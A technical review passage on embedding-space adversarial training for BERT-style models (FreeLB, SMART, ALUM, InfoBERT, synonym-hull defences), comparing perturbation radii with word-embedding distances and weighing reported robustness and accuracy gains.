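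The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If the model gives one of two labels a probability of 90% before the shift and 50% after it, the divergence is 0.37 in one order and 0.51 in the other. The sum, 0.88, is the same in either order. For STS-B, where the output is a score, $\ell_s$ is the squared difference between the scores before and after the shift.

The penalty doesn't use the true label. If the model is confidently wrong about a training text and its prediction stays the same when the embeddings shift, the penalty is zero, and only the ordinary loss corrects the mistake. FreeLB would also train the model to predict the right label on the shifted copies.

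To find $\tilde{x}_i$, SMART first adds a little random noise to the embeddings because, as in earlier virtual adversarial training, the gradient is zero without it. It then takes a single step along the gradient and projects the result. The subscript $\infty$ means the limit applies separately to each number in each embedding, and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001.

SMART rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, then multiplies it by 0.001. This step would move the corresponding coordinate a hundred times further than $\epsilon$ allows, so the projection cuts it back to the limit. Any coordinate whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest ends up at or near $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. In practice, the shift therefore depends mostly on the sign of each gradient entry and hardly on its size.

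With a radius this small, the penalty may have little effect. Near zero, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a shift a hundred times shorter gives a penalty about ten thousand times smaller. Jiang and colleagues set the weight $\lambda_s$ to 1, 3 or 5, which is too small to make up for that. Also, if the two outputs came from passes with different dropout masks, the masks would probably change the output more than the shift did, and the penalty would mostly train the model to give similar outputs under different masks.

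The penalty against forgetting holds the model close to its recent past. At each update, SMART looks for

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{F}(\theta) + \mu \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta), f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\big), \qquad \tilde\theta_t = (1-\beta)\,\theta_t + \beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}$$

Jiang and colleagues call the added term a Bregman divergence, after a family of distance measures used in optimisation. It penalises differences between the new model's predictions and an older model's on the same unshifted texts, so the parameters can change freely as long as the predictions don't. The older model's parameters, $\tilde\theta_t$, are a moving average of past parameters. The experiments used $\mu = 1$. They set $\beta$ to 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards, so the average covers roughly the last 100 updates at first and the last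 1,000 later.

The moving average matters because Jiang and colleagues made only one update for each minimisation, although solving it exactly would take many. If the comparison were with $\theta_t$ itself, that update would start from the model it was supposed to stay near, so the divergence and its gradient would both be zero and the term would have no effect. Because the average lags behind the current model, the term can pull the model towards it.

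Jiang and colleagues also trained BERT with each penalty removed in turn. Removing the adversarial penalty lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MNLI but by only 0.4 on RTE, where the full SMART method had gained 7.7. At least on that small dataset, the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier state was enough for nearly all of the improvement.

### ALUM: adversarial training before fine-tuning

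FreeLB, TA-VAT and SMART start from a finished pretrained model. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the shifts into pretraining, where BERT learns by filling in hidden words. They wanted to improve both generalisation and robustness. Work on images had often found that greater robustness lowered accuracy, but they suggested that the unlabelled text used in pretraining might reconcile the two goals.

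ALUM uses SMART's adversarial penalty, which adds to the ordinary loss a weighted measure of how much the model's output changes under the worst small shift. Like SMART, ALUM limits the shift to a radius of 0.00001 and searches for it with a single ascent step. In pretraining, the ordinary loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden words.

Comparing the model with itself rather than with the label makes sense for hidden words, because more than one word may fit. In "she drank a cup of ___", the original text may have had "tea", but "coffee" would be just as good. Training the model to predict "tea" under every shift would penalize a reasonable answer, whereas ALUM's penalty applies only when a shift changes the probabilities the model gives to words like "tea" and "coffee". Liu and colleagues found that pretraining benefits from a heavier penalty, and set its weight to 10 in pretraining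 and 1 in fine-tuning.

ALUM saves time by adding the adversarial penalty only later in pretraining. BERT was pretrained from scratch on English Wikipedia for 500,000 ordinary steps, then for another 500,000 with the penalty. The paper reports that this schedule largely removed the need for SMART's Bregman term, which it says takes a lot of computation, so ALUM omits the term. For RoBERTa, ALUM started from the published model and continued pretraining with the penalty for 100,000 steps on 82 gigabytes of text, which took seven days on two machines with specialised processors.

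The ALUM paper says that an adversarial step takes "approximately 1.5 times longer" than an ordinary one, which could mean 1.5 or 2.5 times as long. For a fair comparison, the paper also includes an ordinary BERT trained for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as ALUM's one million. If half of ALUM's steps were ordinary, each adversarial step must have taken about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one. Counting passes gives a similar estimate of 2.3 times as long, because an adversarial step needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one.

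Liu and colleagues trained their main ALUM models with adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned another set of adversarially pretrained models with SMART and labelled those separately. When ALUM is compared with FreeLB, the models therefore usually differ in both the algorithm and the stage of training at which it was applied. The ALUM model was also trained on more text than the RoBERTa model that FreeLB starts from.

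### InfoBERT: choosing what the model relies on

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, set out to defend against attacks on the text, mainly word substitution. They state their threat model in terms of embeddings. Let $t_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th word and $o(x)$ the label a person would give. An attacked sentence $x'$ is an $\epsilon$-bounded adversarial example for a classifier $\mathcal{F}$ if

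$$\mathcal{F}(x) = o(x) = o(x'), \qquad \mathcal{F}(x') \neq o(x'), \qquad \|t_i - t'_i\|_2 \leq \epsilon \;\text{ for every } i$$

Each word has its own limit here, so an attacker can move every word by the full $\epsilon$ at once. In a 20-word sentence, the total shift can reach $\sqrt{20}\,\epsilon$, about $4.5\,\epsilon$. This is closer to how word-swapping attacks work than FreeLB's single limit for the whole text. The attacked sentence must have as many words as the original, which rules out added sentences and many paraphrases.

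Wang and colleagues justify the definition by noting that most word-level attacks limit how far a word may move in an embedding space. TextFooler does this, but it measures the distance in its own table of synonym vectors, not in BERT's embeddings. Wang and colleagues also don't train on the region they define. Their theory limits the shift of each word to $\epsilon$, but their training settings either use no shift or apply FreeLB's limit to the whole text.

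InfoBERT's defence consists of two extra terms in the training objective. Both use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$, and is zero if they are unrelated. Training tries to maximise

$$I(Y;T) - \beta R + \alpha A, \qquad R = n\sum_{i} I(X_i;T_i), \qquad A = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} I(T_k;Z)$$

where $Y$ is the label, $X_i$ the $i$-th of $n$ words, $T_i$ its embedding, $T$ all the embeddings together, and $Z$ the vector that summarises the whole sentence in the network's last layer. The set $\mathcal{K}$ contains the positions of certain "anchored" words that InfoBERT selects. The first term amounts to the usual classification loss.

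The second term, the information bottleneck, penalises embeddings for carrying too much information about the exact words. Attackers exploit details of wording that are irrelevant to the label, so a model that retains fewer details should be harder to attack.

Taken literally, this penalty would be useless. Each word has one fixed embedding, so anyone who knows the embedding knows the word, and training can't change that unless it makes two embeddings identical. Wang and colleagues get round the problem by treating each embedding as the centre of a cloud of random points with a fixed width. Information is then lost where the clouds overlap. In the simplest version, with the sampled point at the centre of its cloud, the penalty for word $k$ is proportional to the average of

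$$\|t_j - t_k\|_2^2$$

over the other embeddings $t_j$. Minimising it pulls embeddings towards each other, so a swap from one word to another becomes a shorter move. In principle later layers could undo this by magnifying the smaller differences, the loophole that Miyato and colleagues had closed by normalising their embeddings.

The weight $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 for RoBERTa on entailment to 0.00005 for question answering. Wang and colleagues think question answering needs a lighter penalty because the model has to pick out the exact words of the answer.

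They also prove a theorem about the penalty. If $T'$ stands for the embeddings of attacked text, then

$$\begin{aligned}|I(Y;T) - I(Y;T')| \leq B_0 &+ B_1 \sum_i |\mathcal{T}|^{1/2} I(X_i;T_i)^{1/2} + B_2 \sum_i |\mathcal{T}|^{3/4} I(X_i;T_i)^{1/4} \\ &+ B_3 \sum_i |\mathcal{T}|^{1/2} I(X'_i;T'_i)^{1/2} + B_4 \sum_i |\mathcal{T}|^{3/4} I(X'_i;T'_i)^{1/4}\end{aligned}$$

The left side stands for the gap in performance between ordinary and attacked text, $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of possible representations, and the $B$s are constants. The right side shrinks when the representations contain less information about the words, which is the theoretical argument for the penalty.

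The theorem is a weak guarantee. With three possible labels, neither quantity on the left can exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.1, so the gap can't either, and a bound above 1.1 adds nothing. If $|\mathcal{T}|$ is a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, the powers of $|\mathcal{T}|$ in the bound multiply the information terms by about 170 and 2,300. Even a very strong penalty doesn't remove the constant $B_0$, part of which covers the largest change in entropy (the total uncertainty about $T$) that a finite vocabulary allows. The bound is probably far above 1.1 for any real model. The theorem gives a reason to try the penalty, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works.

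**Anchored words.** The third term of the objective encourages the sentence summary $Z$ to depend on words that are both informative and hard to attack. InfoBERT computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding and ranks the words by the length of that gradient. It treats words with very small gradients, often punctuation and words like "the", as uninformative, and words with the largest gradients as too easy to attack. The words in between are the anchored words. InfoBERT uses these gradients only for ranking and does not perturb the embeddings along them.

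For entailment, the anchored words fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles of gradient size. In a text of 20 tokens, this range excludes the nine with the smallest gradients and the two with the largest, leaving nine. For question answering, the range is the 75th to the 95th percentile. In one entailment example, the first sentence describes two women playing cards next to a pile of poker chips, and the second says they are playing poker. The anchored words include "Two" and "playing".

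A large gradient can mean that a word is fragile or that the answer depends on it, so gradient size alone doesn't distinguish a word the model should rely on from one it relies on by mistake. In a short review whose only clue is "dreadful", for example, that word may well have the largest gradient, and InfoBERT would then leave it out of the anchored set. The harm is limited because the word stays in the text and still affects the classification loss.

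InfoBERT can't compute $I(T_k;Z)$ directly, so it maximises a lower estimate called InfoNCE:

$$\hat{I}(T_i;Z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[g_\omega(t_i, z) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{t'} e^{g_\omega(t', z)}\Big]\Big]$$

Here $g_\omega$ is a small extra network that scores how well a word's embedding matches a sentence summary. The $t_i$ are anchored words and the $t'$ are rejected ones. The estimate is high when the anchored words match the summary better than the rejected ones, so maximizing it trains the main network to build summaries that reflect the anchored words. The weight $\alpha$ on this term is 0.005.

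Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT both with ordinary fine-tuning and on top of FreeLB. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model never classifies shifted embeddings, and the method uses the gradient only to rank words. That version isn't embedding-space adversarial training in the usual sense, so we can't tell from its results whether such training works. With FreeLB, the model trains on shifted embeddings, using three steps and a radius of 0.2 or 0.3.

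InfoBERT without FreeLB takes a third to a half less time to fine-tune than FreeLB. If three-step FreeLB triples fine-tuning time, this version of InfoBERT multiplies it by 1.5 to 2.

### Radii, costs and aims compared

The costs below are relative to ordinary training. Those for FreeLB and SMART follow from the number of passes in each algorithm.

| Method | What training shifts | Norm and radius | Ascent steps | Cost | Main stated aim |
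|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Embeddings, in fine-tuning | Frobenius over the whole text, 0.15 to 0.6 by task (0.01 on WNLI) | 2 or 3 | 2 to 3 times | Accuracy on ordinary text |
| TA-VAT | Embeddings, in fine-tuning, by text and by token | FreeLB's radius for each of two shifts, with relative scales for tokens | As FreeLB | As FreeLB, plus a table of shifts | Accuracy on ordinary text |
| SMART | Embeddings, in fine-tuning | $L_\infty$, 0.00001 for each number | 1 | More than 2 times | Less overfitting |
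| ALUM | Embeddings, in pretraining and optionally fine-tuning | $L_\infty$, 0.00001 for each number | 1 | About 2.2 times per adversarial step | Accuracy and robustness |
| InfoBERT, ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing (the gradient ranks words) | None | 0 | A third to a half less than FreeLB | Robustness to attacks on text |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | Embeddings, in fine-tuning | Frobenius over the whole text, 0.2 or 0.3 | 3 | At least FreeLB's | Robustness to attacks on text |

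The radii differ by much more than the numbers of steps do. In the larger RoBERTa, each embedding has 1,024 numbers. If every number in a 20-token text moves by SMART's maximum of 0.00001, the shift has a Frobenius norm of $0.00001 \times \sqrt{20{,}480}$, or about 0.0014. FreeLB's radius is 140 times as large for MNLI and 420 times as large for SST-2. Because SMART limits each number separately, its total shift can grow with the length of the text, but it reaches only 0.007 at 512 tokens, the longest text the model accepts. If swapping a word moves its embedding a long way, models trained with SMART or ALUM must generalise much further beyond the shifts used in training than models trained with FreeLB.

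Researchers chose nearly all the radii to raise scores on ordinary or mixed benchmarks, and none corresponds to a measured distance between synonyms. FreeLB used the radius that worked best among those tried for each GLUE task, and the choice did not depend on an attacker's budget.

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-space adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no text could produce. They are more cautious in the abstract published at ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, where they promise "higher invariance in the embedding space". Another version of the abstract has "higher robustness and invariance". The "strictly stronger" claim doesn't follow from the reason they give, because an adversary that can make changes no text could produce may still be unable to make the changes that text edits do. For it to be stronger, every word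 swap open to the attacker would have to move the embeddings by less than $\epsilon$. A single typo also often adds a token to the sequence, which no shift in the embeddings can do.

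## Whether text edits fall inside the region covered in training

Zhu and colleagues' "strictly stronger" claim would be true of one-for-one word swaps if their adversary had no limit, because it could then choose the shift $\delta = X' - X$ that turns the original embeddings $X$ into the edited ones, $X'$. With a limit, the claim holds only if every edit stays within the training radius:

$$\|X' - X\|_F \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every } X' \in \mathcal{A}(X)$$

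Here $\mathcal{A}(X)$ contains the embeddings of every text the attacker might submit instead of the original. If an edit falls outside the radius, the model could withstand every shift within the radius and still be fooled by that edit.

Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the shift to preserve the meaning of the text. They assume that a small shift leaves the correct label unchanged, whereas an unlimited one could turn "good" into "bad" while training kept the old label. The maximum shift, or radius, should therefore be large enough to reach synonyms but small enough to exclude words with other meanings. A radius can do both only if a word's synonyms are closer to it in the model's embedding table than words with other meanings are.

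### Distances between neighbouring words

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in BERT in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*. They were investigating why BERT's sentence vectors are poor at showing which sentences have similar meanings, rather than studying attacks.

The table below compares their distances with the limits used in training. SMART lets each number in an embedding move by up to 0.00001, so an embedding of 1,024 numbers can move at most $0.00001 \times \sqrt{1{,}024} = 0.00032$. FreeLB's radius for a whole text ranges from 0.15 to 0.6 across tasks, excluding WNLI.

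| Frequency rank of the word | Average length of embedding | Average distance to the three nearest words | Distance as a multiple of SMART's limit | Distance as a multiple of FreeLB's radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 2,400 | 1.3 to 5.1 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 2,900 | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 3,600 | 1.9 to 7.7 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 4,100 | 2.2 to 8.7 |

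SMART's region contains a word swap only if the two words' embeddings match to about the fifth decimal place in every coordinate. In practice, the original text is the only text in the region. Every other point is a slight displacement of the original words' embeddings, which no attacker can submit as text.

FreeLB's radius is much closer to the distance of a swap. The distances in the table are averages, so some words probably have a neighbour within 0.6. Zhu and colleagues also chose these radii for RoBERTa, whose embedding table may have a different scale from BERT's. If RoBERTa's words were twice as close together, a swap between two very common words would fit within FreeLB's radius for sentiment analysis but not for entailment. No plausible difference in scale would bring a swap within SMART's radius.

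A word's nearest neighbor isn't always a synonym, so real swaps are probably longer than these figures suggest. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) explains that attacks commonly choose substitutes from a "counter-fitted" table, whose vectors have been adjusted to bring synonyms together. Those vectors typically have length 1, so a cosine similarity of at least $s$ means a distance of at most $\sqrt{2-2s}$. A threshold of 0.875, for instance, allows a distance of up to 0.5 in that table, but BERT's pretraining included no adjustment to bring synonyms together.

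Enlarging the radius would bring in words that aren't synonyms. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, report that the average distance between words in the smaller BERT is 1.48. For rarer words, those ranked beyond 5,000, the average distance to the seven nearest neighbours is 1.37. A ball wide enough to include a rare word's synonyms could therefore include a large part of the vocabulary, and training would teach the model to give the same answer for all those words.

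### Several swaps at once

When an attacker changes several words, each swap alters a different column of the matrix. Swaps of lengths $d_1, \dots, d_k$ therefore combine as

$$\|X' - X\|_F = \sqrt{d_1^2 + \dots + d_k^2}$$

Suppose an attacker swaps three moderately common words and each swap moves the embedding by 1.16, the average in the table. The total shift is $1.16 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 2.0$, more than three times FreeLB's largest radius and thirteen times the table's smallest. For three equal swaps to fit within 0.6, each would have to be shorter than 0.35.

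An attacker can change more words in a longer text, but FreeLB's radius stays the same. Dong and colleagues estimate that the average IMDB review allows $6^{108}$ combinations of synonyms, as if 108 words had six options each. Swapping 25 of those words for synonyms at a distance of 1.16 each moves the text by 5.8.

SMART limits the change to each number in an embedding separately, so adding swaps doesn't affect whether an edit falls inside its region. A single swap is already thousands of times too large.

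### Edits that change the number of tokens

A shift has one column for each token in the original text, and it can't add or remove columns. If an attacker inserts a word at the start of a 20-token sentence, every later token moves along by one place. Comparing the two texts position by position then makes nearly every token look like a swap for an unrelated word. At an average distance of 1.48, twenty such swaps give a total shift of 6.6 (1.48 × √20), and the 21st token still has no counterpart in the original.

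Training on shifts doesn't include edits like this insertion, though the insertion won't necessarily do great damage, because BERT can recognise a word in a new position. FreeLB's training also doesn't imitate words changing places, because Zhu and colleagues don't shift the position information.

Deletions, distracting sentences, and typos that split a word into several tokens also change the number of tokens. A typo that produces another whole word, such as "form" for "from", keeps the number the same and amounts to swapping one token for another.

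Even replacing a word with an ordinary synonym often changes the number of tokens. Yang and colleagues needed a single embedding for every word, so they enlarged BERT's vocabulary from 30,522 entries to 59,734 to include the 50,000 most frequent words in their dataset. BERT would otherwise have split about 29,000 of those words, or nearly three in five, into multiple tokens. Most of them are presumably rare, so they make up a much smaller share of running text, but an attacker can deliberately choose a rare synonym.

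Words missing from the vocabulary weakened the defence that Yang and colleagues tested, which brings synonyms' embeddings closer together. Under the synonym-swapping attack PWWS, the trained model's accuracy on IMDB was 64.7% with a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words and 81.2% with 50,000.

### Regions built from synonyms

Some defences build the training region from a list of acceptable substitutes for each word. Dong and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), uses the convex hull of the substitutes' embeddings, which is the set of their weighted averages. The hull therefore contains every listed substitute, however far its embedding is from the original word's.

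A hull also includes less unneeded space than a ball. One word and eight substitutes span at most eight of the 768 dimensions in the smaller BERT. A random direction in 768 dimensions has only about a tenth of its length within those eight, so most directions in a ball lead nowhere near a substitute. Earlier defences used the smallest axis-aligned box around the substitutes. Such a box makes it easier to prove that no listed combination of swaps changes the answer, but it can include far more unneeded space. The box around two words in 768 dimensions can have $2^{768}$ corners, only two of which are those words.

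Most points in a hull still match no word, so ASCC favours points close to an actual substitute. On IMDB, a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS was 75.7% at the setting Dong and colleagues adopted and 61.6% without that preference. The difference was only 1.4 points for a simple model on the entailment dataset SNLI. Training on points that aren't words can evidently be much less effective than training on words, even when every possible swap lies inside the region.

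Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, draw the weights for such averages at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to one, and then adjust them along the gradient to raise the loss. Their method, DNE, also uses random mixtures at test time. It makes several versions of each submitted text (16 in the main experiments), mixing each word with its synonyms, and combines the model's predictions for them. If an attacker has already replaced a word with a synonym, the mixtures will include synonyms of the replacement, which may not be synonyms of the original. DNE therefore trains on a hull that also includes synonyms of synonyms.

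Training on these regions can greatly improve robustness, but the loss of accuracy on unattacked text (clean accuracy) varies. For BERT on SNLI, DNE raised accuracy under Alzantot and colleagues' attack from 19.9% to 61.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.3%. Adding attacked texts to the training data did almost as well, reaching 58.2%. For BERT on IMDB, Dong and colleagues report that ASCC raised accuracy under the same attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but reduced clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. When Yang and colleagues ran ASCC on IMDB, clean accuracy was 81.3%, and one pass through the training data took 100 minutes instead of 11.

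The defender also has to know the synonyms before training starts. ASCC and DNE take their lists from Alzantot and colleagues' attack, which uses up to eight neighbours in the counter-fitted table. Dong and colleagues left building a better list to later work. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still defines a word's synonyms as its $k$ nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. Such a list doesn't cover typos or added sentences, and it can also contain mistakes. If "girl" is listed as a substitute for "kid", training teaches the model to ignore a difference that can change the right answer.

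Broadening the list has drawbacks, because words can have several meanings and chains of synonyms can connect words that mean different things. When Dong and colleagues treated all connected words as the same word, no listed swap could change the model's answer, but its accuracy on IMDB was only 71.3%, with or without an attack. ASCC reached 82.5% on ordinary reviews and 79.0% under Alzantot and colleagues' attack.

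Yang and colleagues' method changes the word embeddings during fine-tuning instead of enlarging the region. It pulls each word's embedding towards those of its listed synonyms and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen words. In one example, the average distance between "substantial" and a group of its synonyms ended up at 0.0004, close to the tiny distance that SMART allows. For BERT on IMDB, the method raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 16.6% to 81.2% and reduced clean accuracy by about one point. It added roughly a minute to each 11-minute pass through the data.

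They then froze the new embeddings and trained the rest of BERT as usual. Its accuracy under PWWS was 79.7%, compared with 22.0% when they froze BERT's original embeddings instead. A large part of BERT's weakness to synonym swaps therefore seems to come from the distances between synonyms' embeddings. The method still depends on a synonym list, and the attacks in these tests also used close neighbours as synonyms.

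Generating real text during training would avoid both the list and the points that match no word. Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, argue that the gap between shifted embeddings and actual tokens limits the usefulness of embedding-space training. They find a harmful shift in the usual way and apply it to a second model that fills in masked words. The classifier then trains on the words this model chooses. However, the procedure does not guarantee that the new words preserve the right answer. If the second model replaced "enjoy" with "hate", training would still push the classifier to give both sentences the same label.

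### Whether stability extends beyond the radius

A model can resist an edit that its training region doesn't contain. Jiang and colleagues describe SMART's penalty as measuring local Lipschitz continuity, which concerns how fast the output can change as the input moves. Suppose the probability of the right label changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance all the way from the original text to the edited one. Then

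$$|p(y \mid X') - p(y \mid X)| \leq C\,\|X' - X\|_F$$

If a model with two possible labels gives the right one a probability of 0.95, that probability has to fall by 0.45 before the answer changes. A swap of length 0.77 therefore can't change the answer as long as $C$ is below about 0.58. Training might keep $C$ that low even if it only shifts the embeddings a little, because the same weights process the original words and their substitutes.

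Training controls $C$ only near the original text. SMART's penalty covers the first 0.00032 of a path 0.77 long, so the output could be flat there and change sharply further along. Jiang and colleagues argue only that their method encourages smoothness near the training texts, which is enough for their purpose of reducing overfitting.

There is some evidence that stability does extend further. In the test of the 2016 method on an LSTM, Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 for each word and reported the best result. They first normalised the embeddings. If they did this as Miyato and colleagues had, an embedding of 300 numbers would have a typical length of about 17, so a shift of length 1 would be small compared with the distance between most words. Training still gave the LSTM some protection against word swaps. (Dong and colleagues had also added a KL penalty to the method.)

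An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that a model can be robust in one region and much less robust just beyond it. They trained a version of DNE on each word and its synonyms, leaving out the synonyms of synonyms. The training region contained every swap available to the attacker, but some of the random mixtures used at test time could fall outside it. Accuracy on IMDB under the strongest attack dropped from 75.4% to 30.4%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. DNE and FreeLB are different methods, so the drop may be larger or smaller for FreeLB.

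### The largest rise in loss near each text

Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 steps of PGD to search for the worst shift when they measured RoBERTa's stability in embedding space. They searched this thoroughly because FreeLB trains with only two or three steps, and researchers working on images had found that adversarial training with few steps can leave a very irregular loss surface, on which a stronger attack succeeds. In a preliminary check, they started the search from 100 random points and found almost the same maximum each time.

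They used only texts that all the models classified correctly: 227 from RTE, 850 from CoLA and 355 from MRPC. For each text, they started with a radius slightly larger than the one used in training and reduced it until a reference model still classified it correctly after the 2,000 steps. This procedure favours the reference model, so they ran the comparison twice, once with a FreeLB model as the reference and once with a PGD-trained model.

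FreeLB had the smallest median rise in loss on all three datasets, whichever model was the reference. On RTE, with FreeLB as the reference, its median rise was 0.00030, against 0.00047 for PGD and 0.00051 for ordinary fine-tuning. These rises are all tiny. Adding the median rise to the median loss lowers the ordinary model's probability for the right answer from about 99.96% to 99.90%, and FreeLB's to 99.93%.

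So on a typical text, a model with no adversarial training also stays stable within this radius. Yet word swaps make an ordinary fine-tuned BERT fail on most film reviews. If RoBERTa is similarly vulnerable, the shifts in this test must be much milder than an attacker's changes.

The medians also hide the texts that matter most under attack. Zhu and colleagues give standard deviations too, which measure how widely the rises vary from text to text:

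| Dataset | Reference model | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | FreeLB | 1.51 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| RTE | PGD | 1.43 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| CoLA | PGD | 1.41 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| MRPC | PGD | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

All three tasks have two possible labels, so the model's answer changes once its loss exceeds about 0.69. A standard deviation of 1.11 with a median near zero means the loss rose sharply on a minority of texts. For example, a rise of 5 on about a dozen of the 227 RTE texts would produce this standard deviation. An attack can succeed on such texts even if the loss barely changes on the typical text.

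Ordinary fine-tuning had the largest standard deviation in every comparison, so adversarial training probably reduced the number or size of the large rises. The comparison between FreeLB and PGD is less clear. When PGD was the reference model, FreeLB's rises varied more than PGD's on every dataset, partly because Zhu and colleagues chose the radii so that the reference model classifies every text correctly within them.

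The test also did not reach the distance of a typical word swap, if RoBERTa's embedding table resembles BERT's. The check with 100 random starts used a radius of 1% of $\|X\|_F$, the length of the text's whole embedding matrix. In BERT, swapping one word in a 20-token text for a near neighbour moves the matrix by about a fifth of that length. The main test began only slightly beyond the training radius and moved inwards. A wider search would be harder to interpret, because it could turn a word into one with a different meaning, and the original label might then be wrong.

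## Accuracy on ordinary test data and why it rises

Training with FreeLB improves RoBERTa's scores on unaltered text, even though most embedding shifts of the size it uses hardly affect a RoBERTa model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. On GLUE's test data, FreeLB raised the smaller BERT's average score from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa's average, for which Zhu and colleagues combined seven models on each task, rose from 88.5 to 88.8.

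The accuracy gains are indirect evidence of robustness if they come from resistance to damaging changes in the input. They might instead come from less overfitting, or from mild disturbance that any random noise would provide. Several experiments help separate these explanations by removing the adversarial part of the training and keeping the rest.

### How large the gains are

Two small datasets, RTE and CoLA, account for about two thirds of the increase in BERT's average score with FreeLB. The test score rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE and from 52.1 to 54.5 on CoLA. On SST-2, which has 67,000 training sentences, it rose from 93.5 to 93.6. On MRPC, another small dataset, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 83.5.

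The next table gives scores on the development sets, labelled examples that researchers hold back from training and use to compare settings. The RoBERTa figures are medians of five runs that differ only in their random seed, with the standard deviation in brackets. For the three largest datasets, Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with RoBERTa's published scores, which have no standard deviations. Jiang and colleagues give none for SMART either.

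| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, FreeLB | BERT, ordinary | BERT, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.6 (1.7) | 88.1 (1.2) | 63.5 | 71.2 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.7 (0.5) | 91.4 (0.7) | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.2 (0.2) | 92.7 (0.1) | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.6 (1.3) | 71.1 (0.9) | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.6 (0.3) | 96.8 (0.2) | 92.9 | 93.0 |
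| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 (0.2) | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 (0.03) | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 (0.1) | 84.5 | 85.6 |

FreeLB's gains on CoLA and STS-B are more than twice the spread between runs, so they are probably real. The gain on RTE is less certain, since it amounts to seven more correct sentence pairs out of about 280. The gain on SST-2 is two more correct sentences out of 872, which a different seed could easily produce.

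Development scores can also overstate a method's accuracy, because researchers use them to choose its settings. On the development set of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, RoBERTa scored 78.8% with FreeLB and 77.6% when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it without FreeLB. On the test set, it scored 72.2% with FreeLB, compared with 72.1% for the published RoBERTa result. More of the gain carried over to the test set on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where test accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.4%.

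SMART's largest gain with RoBERTa, on RTE, also isn't evident in the test scores. SMART raised the development score from 86.6% to 92.0%, but its test score was 87.9%, slightly below RoBERTa's 88.2%. The test comparison favors RoBERTa, whose score came from an ensemble of models first trained on MNLI.

### Overfitting on small datasets

In the table, SMART's average gain is 4.1 points on the four datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples and 0.6 points on the other four, which fits its aim of reducing overfitting. But BERT also started with lower scores on some of the small datasets, so it had more room to improve there.

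A better test varies the amount of data and keeps the task the same. Jiang and colleagues did this with MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several GLUE tasks together and then fine-tuned on one. On the entailment dataset SNLI, adding SMART raised accuracy by 0.6 points with 549 training examples, by 0.8 with 5,493, by 0.3 with 54,936 and by 0.1 with all 549,367. The gain was larger with less data, which is roughly what one would expect if SMART reduces overfitting. On SciTail, a smaller dataset of science questions, the gain was between 0.2 and 0.4 points at every size.

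Using more data improved on BERT's RTE accuracy by about twice as much as SMART did. MT-DNN, which used the extra data but no adversarial training, reached 79.1%.

Jiang and colleagues also trained BERT with only one of SMART's two penalties, either the adversarial one or the one against forgetting:

| Fine-tuning of BERT | RTE | MRPC (F1) | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
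| Forgetting penalty only | 70.8 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 84.8 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 71.2 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| Both (SMART) | 71.2 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 85.6 |

On RTE, either penalty is enough on its own. The difference between 70.8 and 71.2 is one sentence pair, and the forgetting penalty never shifts an embedding. The 7.7-point gain therefore can't be evidence that adversarial shifts in particular are useful. Any method that restrains fine-tuning on 2,500 examples might have done as well.

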